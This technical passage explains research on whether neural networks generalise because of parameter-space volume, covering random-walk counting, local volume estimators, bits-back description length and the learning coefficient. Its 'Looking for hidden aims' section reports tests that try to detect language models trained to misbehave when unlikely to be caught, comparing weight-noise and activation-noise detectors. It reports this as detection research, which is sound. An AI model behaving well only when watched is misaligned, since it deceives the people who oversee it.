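Yang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, found support for the volume hypothesis with more data. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang's team used a method from molecular dynamics to estimate how much parameter volume has each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, most of the volume with low training loss had test performance at least as good as that of carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

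### Counting perfect fits with a random walk

Pakman and colleagues noticed that the negative result came from very small training sets and the positive one from large ones, so they studied sizes in between. Guess-and-check is infeasible at those sizes because, with ten classes and 600 examples, random labels would all be correct about once in 10⁶⁰⁰ tries.

They used networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1, which makes the number of settings finite. Let A be the number of training examples a network gets right and Q its test accuracy, rounded into narrow bins. The aim is to estimate g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with each combination of A and Q. The Wang-Landau algorithm does this with a random walk through the settings:

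1. Start at some setting of the weights, with an estimate of g = 1 for every combination and an update factor f = e, about 2.72.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (three to nine in these experiments) and measure the new network's A and Q.
3. Move to the new setting with probability min(1, g(old) / g(new)), using the current estimates. Otherwise stay put.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by f, and add one to its count of visits.
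5. When the visits are nearly even, typically when the least visited combination has at least 80% of the average, reset the counts and replace f with its square root. Repeat from step 2 until f is very close to 1.

An ordinary random walk would visit each combination roughly in proportion to the number of settings it contains, so it would spend nearly all its time in the most common ones. Step 3 counteracts this by favoring moves to combinations with lower estimates. A move from a combination with an estimate of 1,000 to one with an estimate of 10 always goes ahead, while the reverse move goes ahead once in 100 tries. Step 4 keeps raising the estimate for any combination the walk visits too often. Visits even out only when the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers of settings, and the smaller values of f then refine the estimates.

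A single walk across the whole range would take too long, so the researchers divided the range into overlapping windows. They ran one walk per window, each on its own graphics processor, and occasionally let neighbouring walks swap networks. They also limited the search to networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a band about ten percentage points wide around the most common value. Even so, the slowest case took 645 hours and nearly a billion steps per walk.

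The experiments used three small convolutional networks: a base model with 75,958 weights, a deeper one with 76,282 and a wider one with 151,862. The table gives the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit the training data perfectly, followed by the average for networks trained by gradient descent on the full training set at every step. The number of settings falls so quickly on either side of the most common accuracy that a perfectly fitting setting chosen at random would almost certainly have an accuracy close to it.

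| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
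| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

With 30 examples, a typical perfect fit to the training data is far less accurate than a trained network. For the base model on MNIST, the gap falls from 30.2 percentage points to 16.6 and then 13.5 as the number of examples grows. The gap narrows between 30 and 300 examples in every case. Between 300 and 600, it widens from 8.3 points to 12.6 for the deeper MNIST model, although the accuracy of the trained networks varied by about five points between runs. The researchers also trained every model by SGD with small batches, and with that training the gap widened slightly between 300 and 600 examples in three of the six cases.

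The percentage-point gap also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, which can make random sampling look as if it is catching up even when its relative error rate is not falling. For the base model on MNIST, random perfect fits make 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio does fall against SGD, from 1.6 to 1.4, and against gradient descent on Fashion-MNIST, from 1.7 to 1.4, so the evidence that random sampling catches up is stronger for those two comparisons.

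Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias matters more as data accumulate. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein with Yang and colleagues, but gaps of 5 to 14 points remain at 600 examples, so it requires extrapolating well beyond that number. The networks are also tiny by current standards, and their binary weights need a modified form of gradient descent. The researchers say they wanted to isolate a geometric effect, not to model large-scale training.

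### How many examples random guessing needs

There is a simple reason to expect random guessing to improve with more data. Let p be the probability that a single random draw computes exactly the target function. The target always fits the training data, so guess-and-check stops after at most 1/p draws on average. A function that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). Across about 1/p draws, the chance of accepting such a function is therefore at most about e^(−εn)/p. To bring this below δ, it is enough to have

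n ≥ [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / ε.

So the number of examples needed grows with −log p. If the target has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 740 examples are enough for a 99% chance of an error rate below 10%. The number of parameters matters only through its effect on p. Pakman and colleagues trace this argument to Berchenko's *Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning* (2024) and Buzaglo and colleagues' *How uniform random weights induce non-uniform bias* (2024).

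Buzaglo and colleagues showed why p need not become hopelessly small in a large network, and *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) explains their argument. If a small network can compute the target, a large one can contain a copy of it in exponentially many ways. Suppose each layer of the large network has 100 units and the small network needs only five of them. Those five must copy the small network and receive nothing from the other 95, which fixes their 500 incoming weights. The remaining 9,500 weights in the layer feed units that have no effect on the output, so they can take any value. −log p therefore grows with the 500 fixed weights per layer, not with all 10,000.

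This works when weights come from a finite set of values. If they vary continuously, the chance that a weight is exactly zero is itself zero, so the copy has to keep working when all its weights are slightly off. Madhow and Wang prove that it often does. If a network of width w and depth d can compute the target closely enough, then a random perfect fit in a network of width W and depth D has an error rate of order

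wdWD / n,

ignoring logarithmic factors. They also allow for wrong labels, but the guarantee is then much weaker. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the limit on the error is of order Wε even in suitably deep networks. At a width of 100, this guarantees almost nothing unless well under 1% of the labels are wrong.

### Width, depth and a missing matrix entry

These guarantees cover only random guessing, and Alexander and colleagues prove that gradient descent sometimes does better. They studied matrix factorisation, in which the network is a product of weight matrices and the task is to reconstruct a target matrix from a limited number of measurements. The target has low rank, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. In a 2 × 2 matrix of rank one, for example, the rows are multiples of each other, so if the top row is (1, 2) and the bottom row starts with 2,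 the last entry must be 4.

When the weight matrices are very wide, their random product approaches a matrix of independent numbers drawn from a bell curve, so knowing three entries doesn't help predict the fourth. Alexander and colleagues prove that as width grows, guess-and-check becomes no better than choosing weights at random without looking at the data. An earlier theorem by other researchers shows that gradient descent from small initial weights does recover the target, at least for two linear layers and suitable measurements.

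Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is very close to rank one, so if the target also has rank one, a random product that fits the measurements probably matches the target on the rest too. If the weights are rescaled to keep the product at a constant size, the chance of failure shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the depth. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, guess-and-check got worse with width and better with depth, while gradient descent mostly did well throughout.

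The width result is compatible with the guarantee for random perfect fits because the two assume different amounts of data. Madhow and Wang's limit is only useful when the number of examples, n, is much larger than wdWD, so a wider network needs more examples. Alexander and colleagues hold the number of measurements fixed while the width grows to infinity. Their theorem also fixes how closely the network must fit the data, and it leaves open whether a stricter requirement would make guess-and-check work at any particular width.

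It is also unclear how far the width result applies to ordinary networks. The theorem covers only activations that are symmetric about zero, such as tanh, so it excludes ReLUs. In Pakman and colleagues' ReLU experiments, the wider network had higher random-sampling accuracy than the base model in five of the six comparisons.

### Path dependence

Volume measures which solutions are available, but it does not account for path dependence, the effect of learning order on where training ends. If the network that can sort its training shapes by colour or by form picks up colour in the first few steps, its loss may fall so low that almost no slope is left for learning form. It would then keep sorting by colour even if the solutions that sort by form took up 1,000 times the volume. In Scherlis and Belrose's formula, early learning would have created a density ratio in favour of colour large enough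 to outweigh the volume ratio in favour of form.

An argument from volume therefore works only if path dependence is low. Otherwise, predicting the outcome would require knowing what the network learns first and whether later training can undo it. Low path dependence isn't enough, though, because gradient descent might favor a certain kind of solution whatever the order of learning, which would also change the density ratio.

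To test for path dependence, researchers could train many networks on the same examples in different orders and compare how often each function appears under each order. The Bayesian posterior depends only on which examples are in the set, so if the strong volume hypothesis were true, the order would not affect these frequencies. Two training runs that end at different functions don't demonstrate path dependence, because two draws from the posterior also differ. An abrupt change in behaviour as the data accumulate doesn't demonstrate it either, since the posterior can also switch suddenly from one solution to another.

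The existing comparisons changed the optimiser, the architecture and the amount of data, so they provide only indirect evidence on this. Mingard and colleagues found only slight differences between optimisers that take different routes through parameter space, which suggests that path dependence was low on their small image tasks. Pakman and colleagues' results are harder to explain by volume alone. With 600 MNIST examples, nearly all the perfect fits of the base model have a test accuracy close to 75%, yet gradient descent reaches 88.5%. Whatever the cause, the density ratio in that experiment is large enough to outweigh a very large difference in volume.

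## Measuring the volume around a trained network

Guess-and-check and the Wang-Landau walk estimate volume across a network's whole parameter space, which limits them to small tasks or small networks. Scherlis and Belrose developed a much faster method that estimates the local volume around one trained network, which they call the anchor. The local volume is the probability that random initialisation would produce a network that behaves almost identically to the anchor.

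### The region around the anchor

"Almost identically" needs a tolerance. One option is to accept every nearby setting whose loss on some dataset stays below a threshold. Scherlis and Belrose mostly use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the anchor gives each possible output a probability p and an altered network gives it q, the divergence is

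KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p / q),

summed over the outputs. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If the anchor rates a digit as 50% likely to be even and the altered network says 57%, the divergence is about 0.01 nats, the tolerance in most of their experiments. They average it over many inputs, so the altered network can differ by more than this on some of them.

Computing the KL divergence requires inputs but no labels. The divergence is always zero at the anchor, so it works even when the anchor is a half-trained network with a high loss. It is also stricter than a loss threshold, because two networks with the same low loss can make different mistakes.

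The method counts a setting only if every point on the straight line between it and the anchor stays within the tolerance. The counted settings form a region called a star domain. In the toy model that multiplies its input by a and then by b, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but their midpoint, (5.5, 0.55), multiplies the input by about 3. With (1, 1) as the anchor, the region therefore leaves out (10, 0.1).

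### From distances to a volume

To estimate the volume of a star domain in a network with n parameters, one can proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u from the anchor.
2. Use binary search to find the distance r(u) at which the network's behaviour first exceeds the tolerance.
3. Repeat for many directions and average r(u)ⁿ.
4. Multiply by ωₙ, the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions.

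In symbols,

V = ωₙ × average of r(u)ⁿ.

In two dimensions, ω is π. If the edge is at distance 1 in half the directions and at distance 2 in the other half, the area is π × (1 + 4)/2, or about 7.9.

For a real network this volume can be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose found that some pixels were never used in their handwritten-digit test images, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting the output. They therefore measure the region by its probability under the bell curve used for initialisation. In place of r(u)ⁿ/n, they compute

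∫ ρ(θ + tu) tⁿ⁻¹ dt, from t = 0 to r(u),

where θ is the anchor and ρ is the initialisation density. The average of this integral, multiplied by the surface area of the unit sphere, is the probability of landing in the region. Settings very far from the origin add almost nothing, and the total can't exceed 1.

### Why random directions miss most of the volume

The plain estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible draws is correct. In practice, though, almost every estimate is far too small.

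Take an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with 500 axes of length 1 and 500 of length 100, measured from the centre. Its volume is ωₙ times the product of the axis lengths, or 100⁵⁰⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A random direction points about equally along the short and long axes, and the distance to the edge satisfies

1/r² ≈ ½ × 1/1² + ½ × 1/100² ≈ 0.5.

So r is about 1.41, and r¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10¹⁵⁰. A typical sample underestimates the volume by about 850 orders of magnitude because the short axes stop the search early, however long the others are.

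The missing volume comes from directions that lie almost entirely along the long axes. In these directions r¹⁰⁰⁰ is enormous, but they are sampled only about once in 10⁸⁵⁰ draws, so drawing a million directions instead of a hundred makes little difference. Neural networks have far more dimensions and a wide range of curvatures, and Scherlis and Belrose expect the plain estimator to underestimate their volume by millions of orders of magnitude.

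### Looking along the flat directions

They address this with importance sampling, drawing the useful directions more often and then correcting for the oversampling. They multiply each random direction by a matrix, the preconditioner, that stretches it along flat axes and shrinks it along steep ones. The matrix has determinant 1, so it leaves volumes unchanged.

For the ellipsoid, the ideal preconditioner stretches the 500 short axes by a factor of 10 and shrinks the 500 long ones by the same factor. Every axis then has length 10, and any single direction gives the exact answer, 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A rougher preconditioner still helps: with factors of 5 instead of 10, the axes have lengths 5 and 20, and a typical sample falls short by about 164 orders of magnitude, compared with 850 without preconditioning.

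The axes of a real network aren't known in advance, so Scherlis and Belrose estimate the curvatures. For a quadratic bowl, the length of each axis is proportional to 1 over the square root of the curvature along it. The Adam optimiser already keeps a running average of the squared slope along each parameter, and using this as a substitute for the curvature in a large network takes little extra computation.

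Researchers can compare preconditioners without knowing the true volume, because the estimator is unlikely to give a large overestimate. It is never negative and is right on average, so by Markov's inequality the probability that an estimate is at least 1,000 times too large is at most 1 in 1,000. For an overestimate of at least 100 orders of magnitude, the probability is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If one preconditioner gives an estimate thousands of orders of magnitude larger than another's, the larger estimate is almost certainly closer to the truth.

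On a small network with 4,810 parameters, the estimates based on Adam's squared slopes were much larger than the plain ones, and about as large as those that used the exact curvature along each parameter. The full curvature matrix would work perfectly if the region were an ellipsoid, but it hardly improved on the plain estimator, which surprised Scherlis and Belrose. They suggest that the flattest directions close to the anchor may not line up with the longest directions of the whole region, which would mean the region isn't much like an ellipsoid.

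### One chance in 10 to the power 360 million

The largest network they measured was Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. They estimated the probability that a random initialisation would behave like the trained model, to within 0.01 nats, at about

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸).

"Behave like" here refers to predictions on 20 stretches of text, 10,926 tokens in all. A token is a word or part of one.

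The volume fell rapidly at the start of Pythia's training and more smoothly afterwards. Scherlis and Belrose had predicted a fall, because a network that has learned more should take more information to specify. When they varied the tolerance, the volume grew roughly as the tolerance to the power n/2. The same scaling holds in a quadratic bowl, where multiplying the tolerance by 100 multiplies every radius by 10. Studies of the learning coefficient, the corresponding exponent for the loss at very small tolerances, find values below n/2.

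### From volume to description length

The link between volume and information comes from the bits-back argument. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces this argument to Wallace in 1990 and to Hinton and van Camp in 1993. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) argued that a network generalises well when its weights contain much less information than the training outputs do.

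Suppose a sender uses a trained network to compress the training labels for a receiver. Both have the same list of 1,024 equally likely parameter settings, and 64 of them lie in the region around the trained network. Naming one setting takes 10 bits, but any of the 64 will do, so the sender can use 6 bits of an unrelated message to choose which one to name. The receiver decodes the labels with the named network, then repeats the sender's training to find the same region. The receiver can now see which of the 64 settings the sender picked, and so recovers the 6 bits. Describing the network therefore takes a net 10 − 6 = 4 bits, which is log₂(1024/64).

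The same argument works for a list of any fineness. If each setting on it has probability c, naming one costs log₂(1/c) bits. A region A with local volume μ(A) contains μ(A)/c settings, so the choice among them returns log₂(μ(A)/c) bits. The net cost is

log₂(1/c) − log₂(μ(A)/c) = −log₂ μ(A),

and c cancels. Adding the cost of the labels gives the total description length:

L = −log₂ μ(A) + average over A of Σ −log₂ p(label | input).

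This is a special case of a formula in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), which lets the sender choose settings from any distribution. The network's description length is then the KL divergence of that distribution from the prior, and the total description length is smallest when the distribution is the Bayesian posterior.

Guess-and-check gives a second code of nearly the same length. If the sender and receiver share a random number generator, the sender can draw networks from the prior until one lands in the region, then transmit only its position in the sequence. This takes about 1/μ(A) draws, so the position has about −log₂ μ(A) bits. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) builds a compression method on a refined version of this idea, though encoding a practical network all at once would take too many draws to be feasible.

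By this formula, specifying Pythia 31M takes about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 per parameter. Writing out every parameter at 32 bits would take only about 1 billion, so the estimate is not a good measure of how compactly the model can be described. The volume may still be a large underestimate, or the initialisation distribution may give too little probability to the places where training puts the weights.

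### Networks trained to generalise badly

If two networks fit the training labels equally well, the one with the larger volume has the shorter total description, so we would expect it to generalise better. Testing this requires networks that fit the training data and fail elsewhere, and ordinary training rarely produces them. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, made them by "poisoning" the loss. They took a second set of examples from the same source and rewarded the network for getting them wrong:

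loss = (1 − β) × average of −ln p on the training set + β × average of −ln(1 − p) on the poison set,

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and β sets the strength of the poison. A flexible enough network can bring both terms close to zero.

Their main test used photographs of house numbers. An ordinary network and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly, but they scored 97.1% and 28.2% respectively on test images. The researchers then estimated the volume of the region with a loss below 0.1 around each network, using 3,000 random directions and the plain formula. The regions around networks that generalised well were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger. In a network with 270,000 parameters, a region only about 9% wider in every direction has a volume 10,000 orders of magnitude larger.

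Huang and colleagues also designed a task in which the sensible solution should have little volume. The network had to separate red and blue points arranged in rings. With a wide gap between the innermost red and blue rings, training consistently found a circular boundary. When they narrowed the gap, a circle would still have worked, but a slight change to the weights would have pushed it across some of the points. Training then found irregular boundaries that picked out the red points and kept away from the more numerous blue ones. This result supports the volume explanation more directly than the poisoned networks do, because ordinary training found a different solution when the researchers changed the task.

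Scherlis and Belrose repeated the poisoning test on a 3.4-million-parameter image network trained on CIFAR-10. The poisoned network ended with the smaller local volume, with or without the preconditioner. The result also held when they measured behaviour only on the clean training images, where the two networks were indistinguishable. For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume became the smaller of the two after about 30,000 steps, around the time its results on the poison set and on ordinary test images began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose think the poison at first only slowed learning.

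A poisoned network also has to satisfy more constraints than an ordinary one, because it must get an extra set of examples wrong. These constraints alone could shrink its region, whether or not the network generalises badly. One can separate the two effects by adding examples with correct labels.

### What more data does to the volume

Fan and colleagues trained networks on different amounts of data, then measured the volume of the region around each one using the loss on the same small dataset. On MNIST, a network trained on 60 examples reached 67.5% test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both fit the 60 examples, but the less accurate network had the larger region when measured by the loss on those examples.

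A network that fits 60,000 examples satisfies many more constraints than one that fits 60, and fewer parameter settings satisfy them all, so a smaller volume doesn't by itself indicate worse generalisation. Poisoned examples shrank the volume more than the same number of correct ones, so wrong labels have an effect beyond adding constraints.

These measurements suggest why training on a small dataset doesn't produce the better network. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, networks trained on a given amount of data had larger regions than those trained on more. As Fan and colleagues added data, nearly all the regions shrank. The regions of networks trained on less data shrank fastest and soon vanished, because those networks had too high a loss on the new examples. The region of a better network, which had been small, was then the largest.

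The shrinkage on the image tasks roughly followed a power law over three orders of magnitude of data. For the basic MNIST network, the largest distance to the edge was proportional to D^(−0.18), where D is the number of examples. Ten times as much data shortens that distance by about a third. Because the network has about 235,000 parameters, this reduces the estimated volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude. The exponent depends heavily on the details, though. Lowering the loss threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 changed it from −0.18 to −0.26.

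Two other tasks, separating two spirals and arithmetic modulo 97, didn't fit the pattern. Networks trained on the larger datasets sometimes ended up in smaller regions than networks trained on even more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many such small regions, with a large total volume. That would make the results consistent with the volume hypothesis, but measuring one region at a time cannot confirm their suggestion. They add that the differences were no larger than those between random seeds.

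The arithmetic task also produced grokking, in which a network fits the training data early but starts to generalise only much later. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, training loss hardly changed, test accuracy rose sharply, and the volume shrank steadily. Bits-back reasoning implies that the network should instead move to a larger region as it finds a simpler solution. Fan and colleagues cite compression experiments by other researchers in which complexity fell during grokking. If both measurements are right, a network can become simpler in one sense while the estimated volume around it shrinks.

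When the data stay fixed, networks with larger volumes tend to generalise better. Fan and colleagues found this both with smaller batches and with sharpness-aware minimisation, a variant of gradient descent that searches for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has low loss.

### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody knows the true local volume of any of these larger networks, so the estimates can't be checked against it. Pakman and colleagues' counts cover all the settings of a small binary network, not the region around one trained network with continuous weights. Scherlis and Belrose propose using a slower method based on Langevin dynamics as a reference. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) instead looks at all the settings at a fixed distance from a trained network. Uniform sampling can miss most of the low-loss settings there too, so the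 paper uses importance sampling first and then moves the samples towards low loss in stages.

The missing reference matters most when researchers compare two networks. A ball of radius 10 in 1,000 dimensions has the same volume as the ellipsoid with axes of 1 and 100. The plain estimator gets the ball's volume right but underestimates the ellipsoid's by 850 orders of magnitude. A poisoned network could therefore appear to have less volume just because its region is more uneven. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this risk by reporting estimates with and without the preconditioner, but if both estimates are too low, they can still rank the networks wrongly. Fan and colleagues use the plain estimator and argue that the differences between their image networks are too large for such errors to matter.

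Later tests at EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed the method, were discouraging. Random networks with larger weights or more layers should compute more complex functions and so have smaller local volumes. The group varied weight size and depth in networks with five kinds of activation function and didn't find this pattern. It also trained networks on modular addition, using either ReLUs or GELUs, a smoothed version of the ReLU. The two kinds of network had similar local volumes, but more of the GELU networks grokked.

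### Looking for hidden aims

Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates can eventually help detect scheming. A model that reasons about whether to behave well might need more machinery than one that simply behaves well, and small changes to its weights might disrupt its behavior more easily. Its local volume would then be smaller, even when measured on inputs where both models behave the same way.

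EleutherAI tested this in 2025 on models from the benchmark in *Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024). The benchmark has 324 pairs of language models. One model in each pair is consistently benign, and the other misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught. The task is to pick out the misbehaving model using only inputs on which both behave the same way. The best detection method tested in *Poser* identified 98% of the misbehaving models.

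EleutherAI reproduced the original study's finding that adding noise to the models' activations, the intermediate results of their calculations, worked well. But adding noise to the weights, which is how one measures local volume, barely separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The misaligned models changed slightly less on average, the opposite of what EleutherAI had expected.

EleutherAI also tried to spot unusual inputs by computing a separate local volume for each one. Treating small volumes as suspicious scored 0.38, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best activation-based method scored 0.76. The group said it had no plans to continue this line of research.

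The benchmark's developers deliberately trained its models to misbehave, so these tests provide little evidence about a model that learned to scheme in ordinary training. No one has measured the local volume of such a model.

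## The learning coefficient: how fast near-optimal volume shrinks

Scherlis and Belrose had to pick a tolerance before they could measure a local volume, and a different tolerance would have given a very different number. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded, avoids this choice by asking how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance approaches zero. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. When ε is small,

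V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m − 1),

where log is the natural logarithm and c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A solution with a lower λ loses volume more slowly as the tolerance tightens, so at small enough tolerances it has more volume than a solution with a higher λ.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) defines λ in bits. If m is 1, halving a small tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying a setting twice as close to the best loss takes λ more bits.

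### Two losses on a square

Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If its loss is a² + b², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

Now suppose the loss is a²b². This is the loss of the earlier two-parameter toy model if its target output is 0 instead of 1. The loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the perfect solutions form a cross. A setting is within the tolerance when |ab| is below √ε. In the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive, b can take any value if a is below √ε, and otherwise b must be below √ε/a. The area of that quarter is therefore

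√ε + ∫ (√ε / a) da, from a = √ε to 1, which equals √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

The four quarters together have an area of 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

| Tolerance ε | Area for a² + b² | Area for a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0003 | 0.22 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000003 | 0.03 |

Each hundredfold cut in the tolerance removes 99% of the disc but only about 85% of the cross. The logarithm comes from the point where the cross's two arms meet. Near a point further out on one arm, such as (0.5, 0), the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is still 1/2 but m is 1.

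Watanabe's general method is to change coordinates until the loss becomes a product of even powers, such as u²v⁴. A coordinate that appears with power 2k in the loss and power h in the volume element has the ratio (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. The loss a²b² already has this form, and both coordinates have the ratio 1/2. For the disc, polar coordinates turn the loss into r² and the area element into r dr dθ, so the ratio for r is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Such coordinates always exist for the losses the theory covers, but finding them for a real network is generally intractable.

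### Regular and singular models

In a regular model, different parameter settings always compute different functions, and a small step in any direction changes the predictions in proportion to its size. The loss therefore curves upwards in every direction around a solution. With d parameters, the region within the tolerance ε is roughly an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so the learning coefficient λ is half the number of parameters at every solution.

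A model that isn't regular is singular, and its λ can be much smaller than d/2. It can't be larger, because a smooth loss has no slope at its minimum and so rises at most quadratically nearby. The region within the tolerance therefore always contains a ball with radius proportional to √ε, and its volume can't shrink faster than the ball's. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) explain in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that a direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance adds 1/2 to λ, one in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and one that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. These contributions can be added when each parameter has its own term in the loss, as in a² + b⁴, but not when the parameters are multiplied together, as in a²b².

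Neural networks have many parameter directions that add little or nothing to λ. If a ReLU's incoming weights grow tenfold and its outgoing weights shrink tenfold, the network computes the same function. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. When two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Changing those two outgoing weights by u and v then raises the loss in proportion to (u + v)², which gives λ = 1/2 for the two parameters. Swapping two hidden units also leaves the function unchanged, but it doesn't lower λ because it only produces a separate copy of the solution with the same local shape.

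Redundant layers can make λ much smaller than half the parameter count. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two 10 × 10 matrices in a row, and the target is a full-rank matrix. The data determine the 100 entries of the product, and each entry adds 1/2 to λ, so λ is 50 even though the network has 200 parameters. With ten matrices, there are 1,000 parameters and λ is still 50. A simpler target lowers λ further. If the two-matrix network must output zero for every input, the smallest λ among its solutions is 37.5.

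### Simple for one network

A low λ means that a solution is simple for a particular network to implement, which needn't mean that it has a short description. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, built an example in which the two come apart. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1, and it computes

w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ is very simple, such as copying the input, and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ is the right answer, the solution is at w = 1 and λ is 1/2. If f₂ is the right answer, the solution is at w = 0. The error there grows as w⁸ and the squared error as w¹⁶, so λ is only 1/16. Suppose the two functions differ by 1 in mean squared error. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the lookup table then takes up 56% of the parameter's range when it is the target, while the simple function takes up about 0.1% when it is the target.

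Lau and colleagues therefore agree with Joar Skalse, a critic of the theory, that a preference for low λ doesn't by itself explain why networks favour simple functions. They suspect that the parameters of a real network behave more like source code than like a dial between two fixed functions, which might bring λ closer to program length, but they leave the question open.

### Estimating λ around a trained network

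The local learning coefficient is the λ of the region around one solution. Lau and colleagues define it by drawing a small ball around the trained parameters w\*, inside which no setting has a lower loss, and measuring V(ε) within the ball. They estimate it by disturbing the parameters with random noise and recording how much the loss rises:

1. Start at w\* and record the loss L(w\*) on n training examples.
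2. Estimate the slope of the loss from a small random batch, then move the parameters a little downhill, a little back towards w\*, and a little in a random direction.
3. Repeat for thousands of steps, discarding the early ones.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract L(w\*), and multiply by nβ.

The second step is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the noisy variant of SGD that samples from a Bayesian posterior if it runs for long enough. Each update is

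Δw = (η/2) [−nβ ∇L(w) + γ (w\* − w)] + random noise of variance η,

where η is the step size, β is an inverse temperature that controls how strongly the loss holds the parameters in place, and γ is the strength of the pull back to w\*.

The last step works because of how the volume grows. Suppose the volume of settings with an excess loss below x is c x^λ, and ignore the pull towards w\*. The sampler visits each setting with a probability proportional to e^(−nβx), so the average excess loss is

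∫ x^λ e^(−nβx) dx / ∫ x^(λ−1) e^(−nβx) dx = λ / (nβ).

Multiplying by nβ leaves λ. The constant c appears in both integrals and cancels, so this procedure can't reveal it.

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n. Watanabe had shown that, for large n, the average loss at this β approximates the free energy, a measure that combines fit and complexity. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so if the loss during sampling averages 0.01 above the trained network's loss, the estimate of λ is about 720.

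### How the estimates go wrong

Raising nβ keeps the samples closer to the solution, which reduces the systematic error but makes the estimate noisier. If nβ is too small, the samples can cross into another basin, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns, and the estimate no longer describes the original solution.

Lau and colleagues found the step size to be the most important setting. If the steps are too small, the sampler doesn't spread out enough, and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors push the estimate up, sometimes until the calculation breaks down. To detect these errors, the researchers compute the probability that exact sampling methods use to accept or reject each step. They don't reject any steps, but they tune the step size until the average acceptance probability is between 0.9 and 0.95. They also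 check that the loss has stopped rising, because even a slow upward drift can mean that the estimate is far too low.

The pull γ is meant to keep the sampler from drifting away along flat directions. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets it so that the samples cover the region around the solution but not neighbouring regions. If the pull is too weak, the sampler may find settings with a lower loss than w\*, which can make the estimate negative. If it is too strong, the samples reflect the pull more than the loss.

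A quadratic bowl shows how γ and nβ affect the result. If the loss along one direction is ½μu², where μ is the curvature, that direction contributes

½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1, a direction with curvature 1 contributes almost exactly 1/2, one with curvature 10⁻⁴ contributes 1/4, and one with curvature 10⁻⁶ contributes 0.005. The true λ counts all three as 1/2. In practice, then, the estimate is half the number of directions whose curvature is above a threshold of about γ/(nβ), with a gradual cutoff around it.

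### Checks against exact values

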